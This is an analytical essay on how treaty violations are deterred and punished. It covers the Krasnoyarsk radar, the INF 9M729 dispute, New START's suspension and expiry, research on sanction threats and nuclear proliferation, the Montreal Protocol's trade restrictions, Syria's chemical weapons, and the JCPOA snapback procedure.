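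Reagan told Gorbachev in May 1988 that he could not agree to a period of non-withdrawal from the ABM Treaty until the Soviet Union had corrected its violations. Gorbachev then proposed to turn the Krasnoyarsk site into an international space research centre, and Shultz said this would be fine if no part of the large radar remained. Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, advised Shultz to insist on the destruction of both antennas and the buildings that carried them. In return, they thought, the two governments could issue a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty. This would have been a mild assurance, since it would not have committed the United States to staying in the treaty.

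Gorbachev dropped his conditions in September 1989, when he promised President George H. W. Bush in a letter to take the radar down, according to Koch and colleagues. That month Moscow also stopped making a strategic arms treaty depend on limits to American missile defences, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. In October, Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), he answered complaints, apparently from the military, by saying that the decision would save the ABM Treaty, clear the way for the strategic arms agreement, and entitle Moscow to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England. He had reason to overstate what Moscow would gain by backing down, but the first two benefits he named were what Washington had threatened to withhold.

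Demolition began in May 1990. By then, the Bush administration had privately decided to sign the strategic arms treaty, START, if the work was making reasonable progress. The two presidents signed it in 1991.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The West had leverage when it negotiated the treaty. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) recounts that NATO decided in 1979 to accept new American missiles in Europe while supporting talks to limit the Soviet ones. By the time the dispute over the Russian missile began, the American missiles had long since been removed, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

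In July 2014, after raising the matter privately for about a year, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. American officials later identified it as the 9M729. *Russia's Compliance with the INF Treaty* (Woolf, 2014) describes a meeting in Moscow that September, after which the State Department reported a "useful exchange of views" but said its concerns had not been eased. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with target missiles, armed drones and missile defence launchers in Eastern Europe that could also fire cruise missiles.

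Two analysts who disagreed about much else warned at the time that leaving the INF Treaty would be a poor way to punish Russia. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, wrote that an American exit would be "doing Moscow a big favor". He pointed out that the United States did not need the banned missiles, because it already had intermediate-range cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. Russia had complained for a decade that the treaty denied it weapons it needed, probably with China in mind. It had threatened to withdraw, and Acton thought only the diplomatic consequences had stopped it.

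Thomas Moore, who had advised Senate Republicans on arms control, was far more critical of Obama, but he too argued, in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, that cancelling the treaty would benefit only the side that had a banned weapon. He replied to those who cited Krasnoyarsk as proof that patient diplomacy could restore compliance. Moscow had probably wanted the ABM Treaty more than Washington did, he wrote, but it was unclear whether Moscow wanted the INF Treaty at all. If these arguments were right, r was smaller than f, and no exit threat could have worked, however firmly the United States made it.

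In December 2018 the Trump administration made the threat anyway, declaring Russia in material breach and giving it 60 days to return to compliance. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres and put it on display in January 2019, but did not destroy any of the missiles. In February, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own in reply. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

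Acton had suggested a different penalty. The United States would give Russia perhaps six months to correct the violation. If Russia didn't, the United States would test a new system for detecting cruise missiles, made up of radars on tethered airships, in an allied country in Eastern Europe. If Russia then deployed the missile, the airships and extra air defences could stay. This would have reduced f, the value of the violation, instead of threatening to remove a restraint that Russia might not miss. Nobody knows whether it would have made Russia comply, but it would have left the treaty in place.

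### Gorbachev, persistence and the wish to leave

These are only two cases, and they differ in more than the value of the treaty. Krasnoyarsk was an unfinished radar, while the 9M729 was a working weapon. The Soviet Union also had a new leader, Gorbachev. According to Koch and colleagues, he wanted good relations with the United States and restraint of his own military, while his three predecessors had given little priority to either. He also "wanted and needed a treaty reducing strategic forces", according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019).

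The change of leader must have mattered a great deal, because the ABM Treaty was already valuable to Moscow under Gorbachev's predecessors, who had not given way. But Gorbachev himself defended the radar for four and a half years after taking office in March 1985. His policies are better seen as part of the reason Moscow had so much to lose if the United States left the treaty. By the late 1980s, an American exit would have put at risk the arms cuts and better relations on which his reforms depended, as well as the treaty itself.

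Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American persistence. Two presidents demanded the Krasnoyarsk radar's destruction and rejected every half-measure, even though NATO allies were not convinced that it was part of a nationwide defence. Persistence can't be the whole explanation, because two presidents also pressed Russia about the 9M729 missile for more than five years, and Russia did not comply. At Krasnoyarsk, persistence probably worked by ruling out lesser settlements. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites, and proposed a swap for the American radars, a non-withdrawal deal and a space centre before it ran out of alternatives.

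The refusal to sign START may also have mattered more than the threat to leave the ABM Treaty, because Gorbachev badly wanted START and refusing to sign it hurt the United States less than leaving the ABM Treaty would have. But Reagan had already ignored his own condition once by signing the INF Treaty, which weakened the threat. The Senate, which has to approve treaties, gave the threat some support. It had voted overwhelmingly in 1987 that the radar was a violation, and in 1991 it warned that it would consider the state of the demolition when it took up START. In 1988, however, senators rejected a proposal to hold up the INF Treaty until Reagan certified that the Soviet Union was complying with its other arms control commitments.

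Some also suspected that Washington wanted to be rid of the treaties. A press report in the CIA's files, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, mentions critics who saw the complaints about Soviet violations as part of a plan to amend the ABM Treaty to permit the Strategic Defense Initiative. The suspicion had some basis at the Pentagon, where officials hoped that declaring a material breach would prepare the way for ending the treaty, according to Koch and colleagues. The State Department was strongly opposed. Powell's paper reported a worry that a declaration would provoke Congress into passing laws to keep the United States in the treaty.

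This division may have made the American position more effective. The Pentagon's wish to leave made the threat believable, and the treaty's supporters gave Moscow reason to think that removing the radar would help save the treaty. Soviet leaders were still worried enough to keep asking for a formal promise, which they never got. The United States left the treaty in 2002 for reasons unrelated to the radar.

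In the INF dispute, the chance that the United States would leave the treaty never depended much on whether Russia gave up its missile. The Obama administration wanted to keep the treaty, so Russia could expect the United States to stay in either case. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave, about six weeks before his administration issued the ultimatum, and he complained that the treaty did not bind China. After that, Russia could expect the United States to leave even if Russia complied.

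Even a government that valued the treaty might have refused such an offer, so Russia's refusal does not prove that it put little value on the treaty. Its long record of complaints, which Acton described more than four years before the ultimatum, is better evidence of that.

### Suspending part of a treaty

A country that wants to enforce a treaty without losing it can stop meeting some of its own obligations. The United States tried this with New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To verify the limits, the two sides exchanged data and notifications. Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

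In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) notes that Russia did not use the withdrawal clause and promised to respect the central limits. But it stopped following the verification and notification rules, and Vladimir Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine before Russia would resume participation.

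The United States found Russia in non-compliance and withheld data and notifications of its own. Later in 2023 it tried a friendlier approach, publishing its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, and urging Russia to do the same, Homeland Security Today reported. Neither approach brought Russia back to the verification system before the treaty expired.

Russia had much less to lose from this partial exit than the United States did. Acton had warned in 2014 that Russia might suspend the inspections and data exchanges. He noted that Russian analysts could follow American nuclear forces through American newspapers, while the Russian press revealed far less about Russia's forces. When the United States withheld information in response, it could not hurt Russia as much as Russia's suspension had hurt the United States.

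Russia largely kept to the limits themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above them in successive reports, though in its 2024 report it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argued against extending the treaty because Russia had stopped implementing it and an extension would have bound only the United States. Russia had stopped implementing the verification measures, but it still largely observed the limits on weapons.

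Each side had good reason to fear a full exit, because the other had warheads in storage and room for them on its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines within months, and could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. If both loaded all they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. That threat ought to deter a violation, but the two countries had also planned their new missiles and submarines around the treaty's limits, so perhaps neither much wanted to exceed them.

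New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered in September 2025 to respect the treaty's central limits for another year, and that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. American officials wanted a broader treaty that would cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. On 11 February, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did.

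Lavrov's statement works like a threat to leave a treaty, although there is no treaty to leave. It includes an assurance that Russia will hold back if the United States does, and Russia has the spare capacity to carry out the threat. In May, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still described a Russian increase beyond the limits as a possibility rather than something that had already happened.

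Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

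The United States and Russia have to judge each other's restraint without inspections or exchanged data. The United States already relied on satellites and other intelligence to assess Russia's compliance with the warhead limit in 2024, and could conclude only that Russia "may have" exceeded it by a small number. If either government responds to a similar estimate by loading more warheads, the other has already said, or can easily decide, that it is free to do the same.

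## Do sanction threats stop secret weapons programmes?

A threat to leave a treaty has little effect on a violator that doesn't mind losing it. A sanction threat might still work, because it puts something else at risk, such as trade, aid or military support. But researchers who count sanctions tend to find that most fail. The best-known early count, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, covers 115 cases, and Nooruddin (2011) notes that they judged only a third successful. Robert Pape reviewed the same cases in 1997 and counted only five as successes. He argued that military force had settled many of the others.

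These counts are a poor guide to whether threats work. If a government gives up a weapons programme because it fears an embargo, nobody imposes the embargo, so it is never counted. Most governments that do end up under sanctions had already decided to put up with them. Political scientists call this a selection effect. In a published discussion by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, Matthew Fuhrmann compares it to speeding fines, since counting fines is a poor way to learn about the drivers who slow down to avoid them.

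### How a good threat can leave a bad record

Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, describe Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers's simple 1999 model of the selection effect. An enforcer threatens another state, the target, with sanctions. Weak targets would give in once sanctions began, and tough ones would hold out regardless. The enforcer knows the share of targets that are weak, w, but not which kind it faces. A weak target may therefore bluff by ignoring the threat, hoping the enforcer will think it is tough and back down. To make bluffing risky, the enforcer sometimes imposes sanctions.

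Let G be what the enforcer gains if the target gives in, L the cost to the enforcer of sanctions that fail, and B the smaller cost of sanctions that soon succeed. A weak target then bluffs with probability

h = (1 − w)L / [w(G − B)]

If weak targets bluffed more often than this, the enforcer would always gain by imposing sanctions, and bluffing would stop paying. If they bluffed less often, almost every target that held out would be tough, and the enforcer would never bother. When a target holds out, the enforcer imposes sanctions with probability

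s = T / (T + D)

where T is what the disputed policy is worth to a weak target, and D is what a short spell of sanctions would cost it.

In an example with made-up values, 60 per cent of targets are weak, G is 10, L is 2 and B is 1, so a weak target bluffs about 15 per cent of the time. T is 4 and D is 6, so the enforcer carries out 40 per cent of the threats that targets ignore. Out of 100 targets, about 51 give in to the threat. The other 49 hold out, and 40 of them are tough. The enforcer imposes sanctions on about 20 of the 49, and fewer than four of those 20 then give in. Someone who counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 18 per cent, although about 55 of the 100 targets changed their behaviour.

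Daniel Drezner and others argued that threats might work better than sanctions, but testing this required data on threats. Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev released a first dataset in 2006, with 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) extended it to 1,412 cases in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*. In 567 of these, the enforcer threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success and how researchers treat the 388 cases with no known outcome.

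| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The enforcer got more of what it wanted than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

If settlements count as successes, 262 of the 576 successes came before the enforcer had imposed anything. This is good evidence that looking only at imposed sanctions misses many successes. It doesn't show that a threat is more likely to work than a sanction. Sanctions succeeded in 314 of the 845 cases in which states imposed them, or 37 per cent. The 262 successful threats make up 46 per cent of the cases that ended without sanctions, but this leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. If all the sanctions had followed threats, only 19 per cent of threats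 would have worked, so the true figure lies between 19 and 46 per cent.

Also, almost half of the cases are pure trade disputes, which have little in common with secret weapons programmes. The dataset mostly leaves out standing threats, such as an American law that penalises any country that explodes a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues reasoned that most countries would never have exploded one anyway, so counting each one as a success would vastly overstate what threats achieve. Their reasoning is sensible, but an arms control agreement would rely on this kind of threat.

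It is also unclear how the threats work. In the 1999 model, a threat is more likely to succeed if sanctions would cost the enforcer little, because a weak target is then less likely to bluff. Morgan and Kobayashi tested this and several related predictions on the enlarged dataset and found no support for them. The two sides seemed to pay very little attention to each other's costs and stakes. A study by Timothy Peterson, summarised in Poliscidata's *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*, suggests that targets do watch what the enforcer has done before. He found that they gave in less often if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against another target.

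### Programmes that never began

Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, looked for states that the threat of sanctions had deterred. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) starts from laws that Congress passed in the second half of the 1970s, which committed the United States to penalise countries for taking certain steps towards nuclear weapons. Miller expected the laws to deter countries that depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. He expected countries with little to lose to go ahead anyway, so the sanctions that the United States actually imposed would mostly fail.

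Miller tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on his own list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), found that countries that depended on the United States have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the laws came in, and that this largely accounts for the worldwide decline in new programmes. Sanctions against existing programmes worked in only three of the 22 cases counted in *Stopping the Bomb*, his 2018 book, which Saunders and colleagues discuss. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea since 2002.

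The raw numbers fit this account. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, according to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller. After 1980, only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States.

Miller's theory also explains why sanctions sometimes stop a programme that has already begun. The government must have misjudged the risk of sanctions when it started. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress passed its laws, and did not expect to be punished. Iraq and Iran may have expected sanctions from the United States alone, and gave way, Iran only for a time, after many other countries joined in.

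Such data would wrongly show a country as deterred if it started a programme in secret and dropped it before anyone noticed. These cases are probably rare with nuclear weapons, because making the material for them takes large plants, but they could be common with a technology that is easier to hide.

If Miller is right, sanction threats work mainly by deterring states from starting a covert programme, so a party to an agreement should know the penalty when it signs. A state that goes ahead despite a clear threat has probably already taken the sanctions into account. If sanctions do change its mind, they will take time. In *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, a review of a book with the same title, Davenport (2025) reports George Lopez's finding that sanctions are most likely to change a state's behaviour in their first two and a half years. That may be soon enough to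 stop a nuclear programme, which usually takes much longer, but not a programme that could succeed within a year.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

South Korea began its weapons programme in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Such a plant extracts plutonium usable in bombs from spent reactor fuel. In 1975, American officials threatened to withhold financing for a South Korean power reactor, and warned that the wider relationship, including military ties, would suffer. South Korea relied on American troops for its defence against the North. In January 1976, it cancelled the purchase.

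The threat was risky because South Korea would have had more reason to want the bomb without American protection. But American officials had a strong reason to stop the programme. As Andrew Coe points out in the roundtable, they worried that the Soviet Union or China would respond to a South Korean bomb by giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. South Korea also had a simple way to comply, because others could easily see whether it had cancelled a foreign order. Proving that it had stopped all its own research would have been much harder.

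Taiwan depended on the United States for much of its security and for the fuel for its nuclear power stations. It also gave way, but at first its compliance did not last. In November 1973, its government told the American embassy that it would not acquire a reprocessing plant. By September 1976, the State Department was again writing to the embassy about Taiwan's "Nuclear Intentions", according to the documents listed in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*. Under the threat of losing American nuclear cooperation, Taiwan gave up its reprocessing work and temporarily shut down a research reactor. Some weapons work later resumed, and in January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of it. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor permanently.

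Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, suggests two reasons why Taiwan might have carried on even if it believed the threats. It may have thought it could hide the work, or it may have expected the United States to abandon it regardless. The fear of abandonment was reasonable, since the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 to recognise the government in Beijing. In both rounds, Taiwan gave way on the work the Americans had found. Threatening sanctions could make Taiwan close a known site, but the United States needed intelligence to learn whether it had opened another.

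Pakistan had less to lose than South Korea or Taiwan, because it depended on American aid but had no American garrison. It also had a better alternative in China, which was willing to help it. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s over Pakistan's efforts to make nuclear material, but Pakistan carried on. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the resistance. The Carter and Reagan administrations largely ignored the nuclear programme, and military aid to Pakistan resumed.

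In 1985, Congress tried to restore the threat by making aid conditional on the president certifying every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so until 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and Bush declined to certify again, so the aid stopped. Pakistan already had the means to build a bomb, and in 1998 it tested several. The book that Davenport reviews calls the American approach "erratic and dysfunctional".

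The laws were meant to commit the United States to imposing sanctions, but they let the president make exceptions, and he did so when sanctions would have harmed other American interests. In the earlier model, q, the chance that the enforcer punishes a programme it has detected, fell close to zero for most of a decade. Pakistan depended on the United States throughout, but during those years the dependence was mutual.

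In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary reads these cases less favourably than Miller does. Cleary reviews American efforts in South Korea and Pakistan, along with Iran before its revolution and a West German nuclear sale to Brazil, and concludes that optimism about America's ability to dissuade countries from making nuclear fuel is misplaced. But all these countries had already set out to acquire the technology, and Miller would also expect pressure to be least effective in such cases.

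### Was it the sanctions?

Other nuclear controls changed in the 1970s along with sanctions laws. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and a few years later the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales. Fuhrmann notes that the effects of these changes are hard to separate statistically, since the years after 1970 and the years after 1976 are mostly the same.

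Miller replies that the treaty alone did little to stop weapons programmes. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. In his statistical analysis, joining the treaty and depending on the United States each made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Export restrictions should have held back every country that needed foreign technology, but new programmes stopped altogether only in countries firmly aligned with the United States. This is a strong reply because the Soviet Union also belonged to the exporters' group.

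Another possible explanation for the restraint of America's allies is that a country with American troops on its soil has less need of a bomb. Miller's measure of dependence includes those troops, so it partly measures protection. But he also compares countries before and after Congress passed its laws. Many of the troops were already in place before then, so protection alone would not explain why dependent countries became more restrained afterwards.

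Jayita Sarkar, a historian, doubts that Washington applied the policy consistently enough to deserve the credit. The Carter administration waived its own rules to keep sending nuclear fuel to India after 1978, and it stayed publicly silent in 1979 about a suspected South African nuclear test. Sarkar also argues that the United States could not easily hurt its allies in the 1970s, because it was in economic decline and needed their cooperation. In her view, the sanctions laws calmed critics in Congress "but in reality did little".

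Miller accepts the exceptions but argues that the change in US policy was still large. Before 1964, the United States rarely threatened anyone over nuclear weapons and even considered helping France to build them. Later it pressed its own allies, derailed the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes, and got France and West Germany to be more careful about what they exported. Miller's argument is the more convincing one for dependent allies. But the exceptions may have done harm that his cases do not show. If Peterson is right that targets look at how the United States treated others, every waiver for Pakistan or India slightly weakened the next threat.

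Macdonald's criticism is harder to answer. Miller mostly judges whether a government believed an American threat by whether it complied, but a government can believe a threat and defy it, or give up a programme for other reasons. Miller concedes that records of what these governments said in private would have improved the book, and that he often lacked them because they were still secret or in languages he could not read. His statistics show that dependent countries held back, but they cannot show that their leaders feared sanctions.

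Coe is convinced that the sanctions worked, but thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Coe argues that if the United States had let its friends build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same, and both superpowers would have lost influence. So they worked together to stop everyone. Miller disputes parts of this history, especially how much France's bomb mattered. If Coe is right, the American threats worked partly because a country that defied the United States could not turn to the other superpower for help, although Pakistan could turn to China.

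Coe also thinks that rewards should work as well as sanctions if they are credible and generous enough. He argues that rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both countries expected to receive them whether or not they stopped their weapons programmes. Miller says he never claimed that rewards were less effective in general, and that a stronger formal alliance might have persuaded Pakistan to stop.

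### Overuse and evasion

Miller has become less confident about American sanctions. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a CNAS commentary, he argued that Washington had weakened its threats by punishing countries that had already limited their programmes. In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024), he warned that American sanctions were becoming less effective, which could encourage adversaries such as Iran to seek nuclear weapons.

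Part of the problem is that the great powers no longer cooperate on enforcement. Davenport writes that China and Russia have shielded North Korea from further United Nations sanctions, despite its blatant violations of the existing ones. This probably matters a good deal, because in the dataset of Morgan and colleagues, the target gave in to 51 per cent of sanctions efforts by several states, but only 31 per cent of those by a single state. Some of the gap may exist because states join forces more readily when they expect to succeed. But Poliscidata's *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages* summarises a study that tried many statistical models, in which the involvement of an international institution was associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions.

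Other countries can also help a target evade sanctions. In the opinion piece *Biden’s Sanctions Strategy Cannot Stop an Iranian Nuclear Weapon*, Rezaei (2022), a critic of the policy, argues that Iran became very good at evading them, partly with Chinese and Russian help. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and reimposed severe sanctions in 2018, Iran sped up its uranium enrichment.

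On 24 August 2026, with the United States at war with Iran, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced another set of sanctions, which he called "an economic D-Day". A columnist, in NOW Lebanon's *The Last Available Weapon* (2026), dismissed sanctions as what Washington announces when it has no policy towards Iran. Juan Zarate, a former US Treasury official, says in K2 Integrity's *Juan Zarate on U.S. Economic and Financial Leverage Against Iran* (2026) that the sanctions and an American naval blockade do give Washington leverage, but that they take time to produce results. He thinks much depends on how far Washington will go in threatening the countries that still trade with Iran.

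Heavy use of sanctions can weaken the threat of further ones. The threat depends on what the target still has to lose, and a country that has lived under severe sanctions for years has already lost much of that. It has also had time to find other customers and banks. If the enforcer can threaten only a slightly tighter embargo, the target has little reason to give up a programme for which it has already endured so much.

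Still, Iran is weak evidence that sanction threats in general have lost their force. It depended little on the United States even in the 1980s, and Miller's theory would have predicted its defiance even if the threats were as strong as ever. A better test would be whether they still deter countries with a lot to lose. Davenport names Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey as possible future proliferators. All three have close military ties to the United States and would suffer more from American sanctions than Iran or North Korea would. But Washington also values those ties and might hesitate to risk them, as it did with Pakistan.

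## Can a group of states bind itself in advance to punish a violator?

Sanctions by several states succeed more often than sanctions by one, but each state would rather leave the cost to the others. Suppose ten countries trade with a violator, and each would gain 5 if the violator stopped. Each country that joins an embargo raises the chance of stopping it by 8 percentage points and loses 1 in trade. If all ten join, the chance is 80 per cent, and each has an expected net gain of 3. But by joining, a country raises its own expected gain by only 0.4 and loses 1, so it does better to stay out whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody imposes the embargo. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

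The problem is worse with real embargoes, because a country that stays out can take the business the others gave up. A group of states can try to get around this by choosing a penalty its members would want to impose anyway. It can also agree on the penalty before anyone cheats and make it a legal duty.

### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop buying these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to those countries. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. An outside country could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

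The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made staying out less profitable as more countries joined, whereas an ordinary embargo makes it more profitable. Suppose a country saves 6 by continuing to use the old chemicals and loses 0.2 in trade for every member of the treaty. If the treaty has 20 members, the country loses 4 and stays out. If it has 40, the country would lose 8, so it joins.

Members also had a selfish reason to impose the restrictions. Without them, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold the chemicals back, so members would have paid for the phase-out and gained little. In his later work on the protocol, Barrett says this is why the threat was credible.

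By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, so no member was left to punish for staying out. The trade restrictions don't fully explain this, since a fund paid developing countries to switch and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

Secret cheating by a member is a different problem. In 2018, scientists reported that someone was releasing a banned chemical, CFC-11, and later traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers without facing any trade penalty, and emissions fell. A ban on a weapon would also be harder to enforce through trade, because members would have to cut off trade in other goods and would usually lose by doing so.

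### Syria and the need for a second vote

The UN Security Council can legally require every UN member to impose sanctions, which in principle solves the collective-action problem, but it is hard to get the council to vote for them.

In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and gave up the stockpile it declared. The UN Security Council, including Russia, unanimously decided that if Syria used chemical weapons again or otherwise failed to comply, it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force.

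The council would still have to vote on those measures after a violation. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces later used chlorine in several attacks, and sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Later that year, vetoes by Russia, Syria's ally, ended the investigators' mandate. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and Britain and France joined it in further strikes a year later, all without the council's approval.

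No country has a veto in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members voted in 2018 to let it name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a very mild penalty for a government fighting for its survival.

### Turning the veto around

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, allowed UN sanctions to return without a second vote to impose them. Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the UN Security Council's ordinary rules, Russia or China could have vetoed the return of UN sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators therefore added a snapback, a procedure that restores lifted sanctions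 unless the council votes to keep them lifted. The council approved the snapback by 15 votes to none, according to its 2015 meeting record.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| What passing it takes | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
| What happens if it fails | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
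| Whom a veto helps | The violator | The enforcers |

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* sets out the procedure. Under paragraph 7, the council ended its sanctions resolutions of 2006 to 2010 once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal.

Paragraph 11 lets any "JCPOA participant State" start the snapback by notifying the council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal. The state doesn't need a finding by inspectors or the agreement of any other state. The council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the council's president must do so.

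If the council doesn't pass that resolution, paragraph 12 brings the old sanctions back at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Any permanent member could also veto that decision.

Under paragraph 13, the sanctions stay lifted if the state that started the process reports within the 30 days that the problem has been resolved. The paragraph also records Iran's warning that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal.

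Paragraphs 14 and 15 protect companies from retroactive penalties for business that was consistent with the deal and the old resolutions. This made a snapback less costly for Iran's trading partners, who might otherwise have opposed it more strongly.

Paragraph 8 set the whole arrangement to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, when the council would also stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. Under paragraph 9, this would not happen if the sanctions had already returned.

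Under the deal's dispute procedure, a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board can consider a complaint for up to 35 days, unless the parties agree to extend that period. A complaint could lead to sanctions in about nine weeks, including the snapback, compared with the two years or more that a dispute can take under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

### The American attempt of 2020

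The United States, which had left the nuclear deal in May 2018, was the first to try the snapback. On 14 August 2020 it asked the UN Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that would soon expire, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. To start the snapback, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the council six days later that Iran was violating the deal.

The Trump administration argued that it could still use the snapback because Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name among the participants. According to the United States Institute of Peace (2020), Britain, France and Germany replied that the United States had "ceased to be a participant" when it left. Iran added that a state could not claim rights under an agreement it was breaking, and that the United States had skipped the dispute procedure.

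The text allowed both readings, and no court had authority to choose between them. The other members settled the matter by refusing to treat the American letter as a notification. Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) recounts that 13 of the 15 members objected in writing, and that the council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, said he could take no further action without consensus.

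After the 30 days, Washington announced that the sanctions were back. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, declined to act on them because of "uncertainty" over their status, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions*. The Biden administration dropped the American claim in February 2021.

The procedure required no vote, but it still depended on other states accepting that whoever started it was entitled to do so. In 2020 they refused to accept this, which protected the deal from a government that wanted to destroy it. States friendly to a violator could use the same tactic to block its punishment.

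### The European ultimatum of 2025

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, were undoubtedly still participants. They accused Iran of breaking the deal's limits from 2019 onward, but for years did not use the snapback.

In June 2025, Israel fought a 12-day war with Iran, and the United States joined in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Afterwards, UN inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. By the IAEA's figures, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons.

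On 8 August, the three foreign ministers wrote to the UN threatening a snapback unless Iran agreed to a diplomatic solution or an extension of the deadline by the end of the month (letter published by the UK government as *Iran nuclear*, 2025). They offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Talks that month failed (Arms Control Association, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*).

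On 28 August, the E3 (2025) notified the council, "each acting individually in our national capacity". They had decided to act before they lost the power to do so in October, according to TRT World's *Britain, France and Germany move to trigger UN sanctions on Iran* (2025). The expiry date made their threat easier to believe because they could not put off the decision indefinitely. It also left Iran only a few weeks to settle a dispute that had lasted years.

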